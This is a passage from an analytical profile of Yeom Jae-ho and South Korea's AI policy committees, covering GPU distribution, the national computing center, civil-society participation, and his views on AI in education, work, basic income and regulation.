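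Lim Moon-young, head of the organisation Future Transition, became the full-time vice-chair when the new committee met on 8 September. Neither Shin & Kim nor the Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched* mentioned Yeom's departure. His two-year term would have run until September 2026, but his post most likely ended a year early, with the old committee. The exact date is unknown, and he may have left sooner. The Financial News profile that still called him vice-chair in March 2026 is probably out of date.

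Lawmakers later amended the AI Basic Act to match. Article 7 of the amended text, dated 20 January 2026, names the new body (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The law had included Yeom's committee for a year, but the committee ceased to exist before the law took effect.

The new committee published its plan in February 2026, eleven months after the deadline of Yeom's committee. South Korea had lacked a comprehensive plan under Yeom. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) covers twelve areas, including defence, culture and regional economies, and reports that members held about a hundred meetings in three months to write the first draft.

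Having a full-time vice-chair did not bring much continuity. Lim left on 12 May 2026 to run for the National Assembly, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon stood in for him, the Asia Business Daily reported in *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), whose translated title garbles Bae's name. Ha Jung-woo, a former Naver executive and presidential AI adviser, took over on 31 August, according to Money Today's *Newly appointed Vice Chairman Ha Jeong-woo of the AI Strategy Committee* (2026). Some people did carry over from Yeom's time, including Bae, who had sat on the old committee while he headed LG's AI research, as his CV from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) shows.

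### What became of the chips and the computing center

The government did get many GPUs. In May 2026 the new committee announced that it had distributed 13,000: 4,000 to companies, universities and research institutes, 3,000 to national projects and 3,000 to teams building Korean AI models. These shares total only 10,000, so either the 13,000 figure is wrong or the report left out some recipients. In December 2025 the government approved the plan for distributing the GPUs, so most users probably received them later than the February plan had intended.

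Plans for the computing center changed more. In April 2025 the government expected to found the joint company by October and open the center by 2027. In September it was still looking for investors, probably because the original terms had put them off, and it offered better ones. Private companies could now own more than 70 per cent of the company, where the limit had been 49, and the center no longer had to use Korean chips for half of its capacity.

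A group led by Samsung SDS took on the project, and construction began in Haenam, in the south-west, on 3 August 2026. By then even the target of 15,000 GPUs by 2028 was open to change. Officials said they would choose the number and type of chips according to the market (Money Today, *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible*), which is sensible when better chips come out every year. But the government had not settled how much of the center would serve public projects, and it will have to negotiate that with the private companies that hold most of the shares.

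The center that Yeom's committee backed is under construction, but the state has less control over it, and it no longer guarantees Korean chipmakers a market.

### Who had a seat

The Digital New Order Council included groups representing consumers, older people and disabled people. The best-known members of the next council came from large companies. On the National AI Committee, three of the five subcommittee chairs were computer scientists, including the chair for safety and trust, and none came from a consumer group or a trade union. The decree allowed the president to appoint experts on society and the humanities, so the other private members may have been more varied.

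Civil-society groups objected mainly to the policies. In June 2025 five of them, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, criticised the new government for putting AI promotion first and proposed stronger protection for democracy and human rights, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025). In January 2026, 17 groups said that the draft action plan paid too little attention to risks, data protection and the responsibility of AI companies, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026). Both statements came after Yoon's fall and concerned Lee's government, so neither directly criticised Yeom's committee, though it too had focused mostly on chips and industry.

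In 2026, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* asked more directly whether citizens and workers had a meaningful say in AI policy. The new committee had invited public comments on its draft plan in December 2025. When Ha became vice-chair in August 2026, he promised to spread the benefits of AI across regions, generations and social classes, but he did not offer citizens' groups or unions seats on the committee.

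## What he has said about AI, learning, work and rules

Ministries and other experts wrote most of the councils' and the committee's papers, so these are poor evidence of what Yeom thinks. His own views appear in interviews and speeches from 2023 to 2026, mostly about education. Financial News reported that in early 2026 he published a book on educational reform in the AI era, but did not give its title. The book's argument is probably close to what he told the newspaper that March.

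Yeom makes much the same argument each time. In the twentieth century, companies adopted scientific management, Frederick Taylor's method of splitting production into small tasks, and people worked like parts of a machine. Schools prepared them for this by rewarding memory and quick, correct answers. Now that AI does such work better, Yeom argues, both schools and jobs have to change. He gave the longest version to Ko Young-sun, head of an education research body, in *태재대학교 염재호 총장과의 만남* (Korean Educational Development Institute, 2025).

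### Does AI weaken thinking?

When Financial News suggested that AI might weaken students' critical thinking and memory, Yeom replied that he knew about 100 phone numbers by heart as a student in the 1970s and now cannot remember two, but does not believe his mind has declined. Engineering schools at the time argued over whether to allow calculators, and people who drafted by hand insisted they could not think any other way. He expects AI to free people from useless skills in the same way and push them towards higher ones.

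Phone numbers are a weak example because nobody needs them to understand something else. The calculator is a better one, but a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. AI can do a whole assignment, including choosing the method and writing the conclusion, so a student can skip the practice that would have built the higher skill. Yeom told Ko that universities should train the "muscles" of knowledge, by which he meant critical thinking and self-directed learning, but students don't build those skills when AI does the work for them.

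To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare how well students who had learned with AI and those who had learned without it solved new problems unaided. Yeom offered Financial News only his own memory and the history of older tools as evidence. Ko was more worried, writing in a column in the same issue of the institute's magazine that some studies had found that students who relied too much on AI might become less creative. He also wrote that more students were using it for homework and exam answers. He named no study, so his warning is not strong evidence either.

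The new president of KAIST, Bae Choong-sik, has drawn a different practical conclusion. He said at a press conference in August 2026 that students of basic science and the humanities should first learn to write, think, discuss and present at some distance from AI (정, 2026, *'Beyond Now' 외친 배충식 KAIST 총장 "AI에 지배당해선 안 돼*). KAIST plans three levels of courses: without AI, with AI, and on designing and directing AI.

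Yeom and Bae agree on a good deal. Both want students in every field to use AI, and Taejae devotes its first year to general skills such as critical thinking. They seem to differ over whether students need a period without AI. Bae's approach is safer, because a university can more easily introduce AI in the second year than teach a graduate a skill he never practised.

Yeom also argues that AI's arrival in universities is irreversible. He compared debating whether to let it in to arguing in the late nineteenth century about whether to adopt modern education, when Japan was already founding universities and Koreans still went to village Confucian schools. He said science and engineering students at the top universities in Seoul often take questions about their experiments to AI instead of their professors. He is surely right that universities cannot keep AI out, and Bae does not want them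 to, but that leaves open which parts of a course should use it.

Yeom's curriculum depends on a guess about which abilities AI will not take over. He told Ko that the general abilities Taejae teaches, such as creativity and empathy, were hard for AI to replace. Keystone's summary of its 2025 interview makes the stronger claim that AI cannot replicate creativity or tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words. This is a risky basis for a curriculum. In a speech to business leaders in Seoul in May 2024, Yeom himself listed art and singing among the things AI was already doing, as Choi (2024) reported in *University president proposes strategies to thrive in AI-driven era*. A better reason to teach critical thinking is that, however capable AI becomes, someone who cannot reason cannot tell whether its answers are any good.

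### What he wants schools to change

Yeom told Ko that reform had to start well before university. He would bring the flipped class into schools. Short videos and AI tutors would explain formulas, and pupils would spend lessons analysing real data and testing hypotheses in teams. He wants less weight on the national university entrance exam, less paperwork for teachers, and more routes back into education for adults who change careers. He argues that because AI can pass on knowledge, teachers can go back to being mentors who know each pupil and help form their character, which makes good teachers more necessary.

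He wants schools to grade portfolios, long projects, presentations and records of discussions as well as exams, and to count failed attempts as part of the learning. This could reward abilities that a timed test misses. But AI has made written projects much harder to trust, as Ko's remark about homework suggests. A supervised exam at least shows what a pupil can do alone. Live discussions and presentations are harder to fake, though they take a lot of teachers' time in large classes.

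A private high school that Yeom visited in China impressed him. The school was about four years old, charged the equivalent of about 20 million won a year and had many more applicants than places. A face-recognition system recorded attendance as pupils arrived, and several cameras filmed each lesson. Afterwards pupils could find the point where they had stopped understanding and watch it again. A dashboard showed each pupil's abilities as a hexagon that changed from term to term. Yeom had also seen software that adjusted mathematics lessons to each pupil's mistakes, speed and concentration. He said that at this pace an enormous gap in education would open within ten years.

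He did not mention privacy when he described the school, and the accounts of Taejae's own monitoring don't mention it either. As president of Korea University he had thought it unnecessary to check every student's attendance, but he praised this school, which did so by camera. He may see a difference between checking up on students and collecting data to help them, but the same recordings serve both purposes.

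### Changing 10 per cent of a university

Yeom does not expect large universities to reform all at once. In March 2026 he advised them to run an internal experiment that changed 10 per cent of what they did. They could give at least a tenth of their undergraduates personalised teaching with AI support, and add online courses or semesters in other countries. He admitted this would need significant investment, but thought changing even 5 per cent would give a university a great competitive advantage.

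He told Ko that as president of Korea University he had wanted to set up an innovative undergraduate college similar to what became Taejae, but practical difficulties and opposition stopped him. His advice to start small therefore comes from that failed attempt.

Starting small also lets the university compare the 10 per cent with everyone else, an advantage Yeom did not mention to Financial News. For a fair comparison, it would have to choose the students by lottery from those who applied, because volunteers for a new programme are probably keener than average.

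He thinks government rules are part of the problem. He told Ko that if the state judges every university by research output and the share of courses in English, they all imitate a few research universities in Seoul, and universities that concentrate on undergraduates cannot develop. He also told Financial News that two or three decades of judging professors by their research had led them to neglect undergraduate teaching.

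Yeom went further in the same interview and predicted that the four-year degree would eventually break down. He pointed out that the software company Palantir hires people straight from high school, that people can take Stanford and Harvard courses online through Coursera, and that some subjects take only six months to learn. Yet he runs a university with a four-year programme and has just added a graduate school. He could answer that Taejae's students spend those years developing general abilities and living abroad, which no online course can offer. That might make its degree better than others, but employers' willingness to hire people without degrees would still threaten Taejae.

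### Work after the salary

In March 2023 Yeom told The Asia Business Daily that work would probably change more than anything else in the digital age. He was frustrated that politicians were arguing over whether to limit the working week to 52 or 60 hours. He said counting hours made sense when people had to be in a factory, but employees of Woowa Brothers, a Korean technology company, could spend a month in Europe and work online. He thought people should decide how much work to do in a given day or week, and that it was ridiculous for the government to punish employers over hours.

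A limit on hours also protects people from overwork, and someone who can work anywhere may need that protection more than a factory worker who goes home at the end of a shift. The digital charter that Yeom's council discussed later that year included rest from digital work. Yeom still measures time himself. He told Ko that staff at Taejae record their meetings and working time on a platform, and that AI analyses the data to see which teams cooperate well and where they are inefficient. Employees who help a colleague receive digital coins, which count towards their year-end bonus. This system may be fairer than pay by seniority, which Taejae has dropped, but it involves closer supervision than a time clock.

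By 2026 he was predicting the end of much of the work itself. He told 윤 in July that robots would take over production and AI would take over office work, which he said had grown throughout the twentieth century because large-scale production needed managing. This argument applies less well to the many office workers who handle tax, insurance, hospital records or lawsuits. Factory robots would not make those tasks disappear, so AI would have to take over each one separately.

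In the March interview, he called living on a company salary an exception that has lasted only about a hundred years. Before that, most families grew their own food, and in the eighteenth century many people starved. He said AI may free people from depending on a salary, and a universal basic income may follow, so nobody would have to fear hunger or homelessness. People would then start their own ventures and create new works. With Ko, he described this as a move from *homo faber*, the human who works, to *homo ludens*, the human who plays.

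The history only weakly supports the forecast. Something recent will not necessarily end soon, and Yeom's own account of the eighteenth century shows how badly many people lived before salaries were common. How well people would live without salaries therefore depends on the basic income, and he did not tell Financial News how large it would be or who would pay for it. In the same interview he suggested that governments might eventually play only a minimal role. But a basic income would be one of the largest programmes any government has run, and the government would need the power to tax whoever owned the robots and the AI.

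At the November 2026 conference where Yeom described his teaching, Yap Peng Tan, provost of VinUniversity in Hanoi, gave reasons to expect slower change. According to Jhoo, Tan cited reports that 95 per cent of organisations had yet to see measurable economic benefits from their investments in AI. He added that the steam engine took about 60 years to bring meaningful gains in productivity, electricity 40 and the internet 25, while the public had had AI for about four. Each wait was shorter than the one before, however. The figures also measure gains to organisations, not jobs, and a company can stop hiring clerks well before its financial results improve.

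Yeom's only dated forecast about work came in the May 2024 speech, when he said that 85 per cent of jobs in 2030 would be ones that did not exist in the twentieth century. Choi's report gives no source for the number. If it refers to workers, it is almost certainly wrong, because teachers, nurses, cooks, drivers and shop assistants existed in 2000 and will not shrink to a small minority by 2030. If it refers to job titles, it could come true without much change in the work people do, since a marketing manager who now runs social media accounts has a new title but rather similar work. He gave no date for the end of salaried employment or the coming of a basic income, so employment figures cannot yet confirm or refute those forecasts.

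### Pollution and drug approval

Yeom made his clearest argument for rules in the March 2023 interview, soon after he became chair of the Digital New Order Council. He said mass production had made humanity prosperous, but nobody had paid attention in advance to the pollution and waste that people were now struggling to deal with. He wanted to set out the problems of digital technology earlier, including false information and plagiarism through ChatGPT, phone fraud, pornography and hacking.

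The comparison with pollution partly holds, because companies often profit from a technology without bearing the harm it causes, and changing the technology is expensive once a whole economy depends on it. But phone fraud, online pornography and hacking were already common in 2023, so it was too late to anticipate much of his list. Countries also cleaned up their air and rivers largely by setting limits and penalising those who broke them, and a charter of principles would not have achieved this.

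He told The Asia Business Daily that the charter was only a beginning, and that changes on particular issues would follow. He also suggested a national data office that would go beyond the existing statistics office, because he thought it crucial to gather all data in one place. A single collection could help the government notice new harms early, but it would also be an attractive target for the hackers he was worried about.

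Yeom wanted South Korea to set standards that other countries would follow, and he compared this to drug approval in the United States. Anyone can develop a new drug, he said, but it needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration to be recognised. He thought the country's success with television dramas and music had given it the confidence to try something similar for digital technology.

The FDA does show that one country's test can matter to companies everywhere, because the agency can keep an unapproved drug out of a very large and profitable market. The Digital Bill of Rights was not binding even in South Korea, whose market is far smaller, so a foreign AI company lost nothing by ignoring it. Drugs are also easier to test than AI models. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, and a trial can measure whether patients get better. People use the same AI model for thousands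 of purposes, and its developer can change it after release. A closer equivalent to the FDA would be a law requiring developers to test their models for particular dangers before selling them in South Korea, and again after major changes.

By March 2026 Yeom expected companies to take far more responsibility for setting social agendas as governments did less. He offered this as a forecast and may not welcome it. Still, the forecast fits badly with his story about pollution, in which industry created the problem and failed to deal with it in time.

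The harms Yeom listed in 2023 all come from people misusing technology, not from losing control of AI itself. In his column, Ko described a forecast that by 2027 AI might improve itself beyond human control and cause a catastrophe, but his conversation with Yeom was about education. Neither The Asia Business Daily nor Financial News asked Yeom about this danger. Financial News also did not ask him about the AI Basic Act, although it had taken effect two months earlier. These interviews therefore do not show how seriously he takes the danger, or whether he thinks the law is too strict or too weak.
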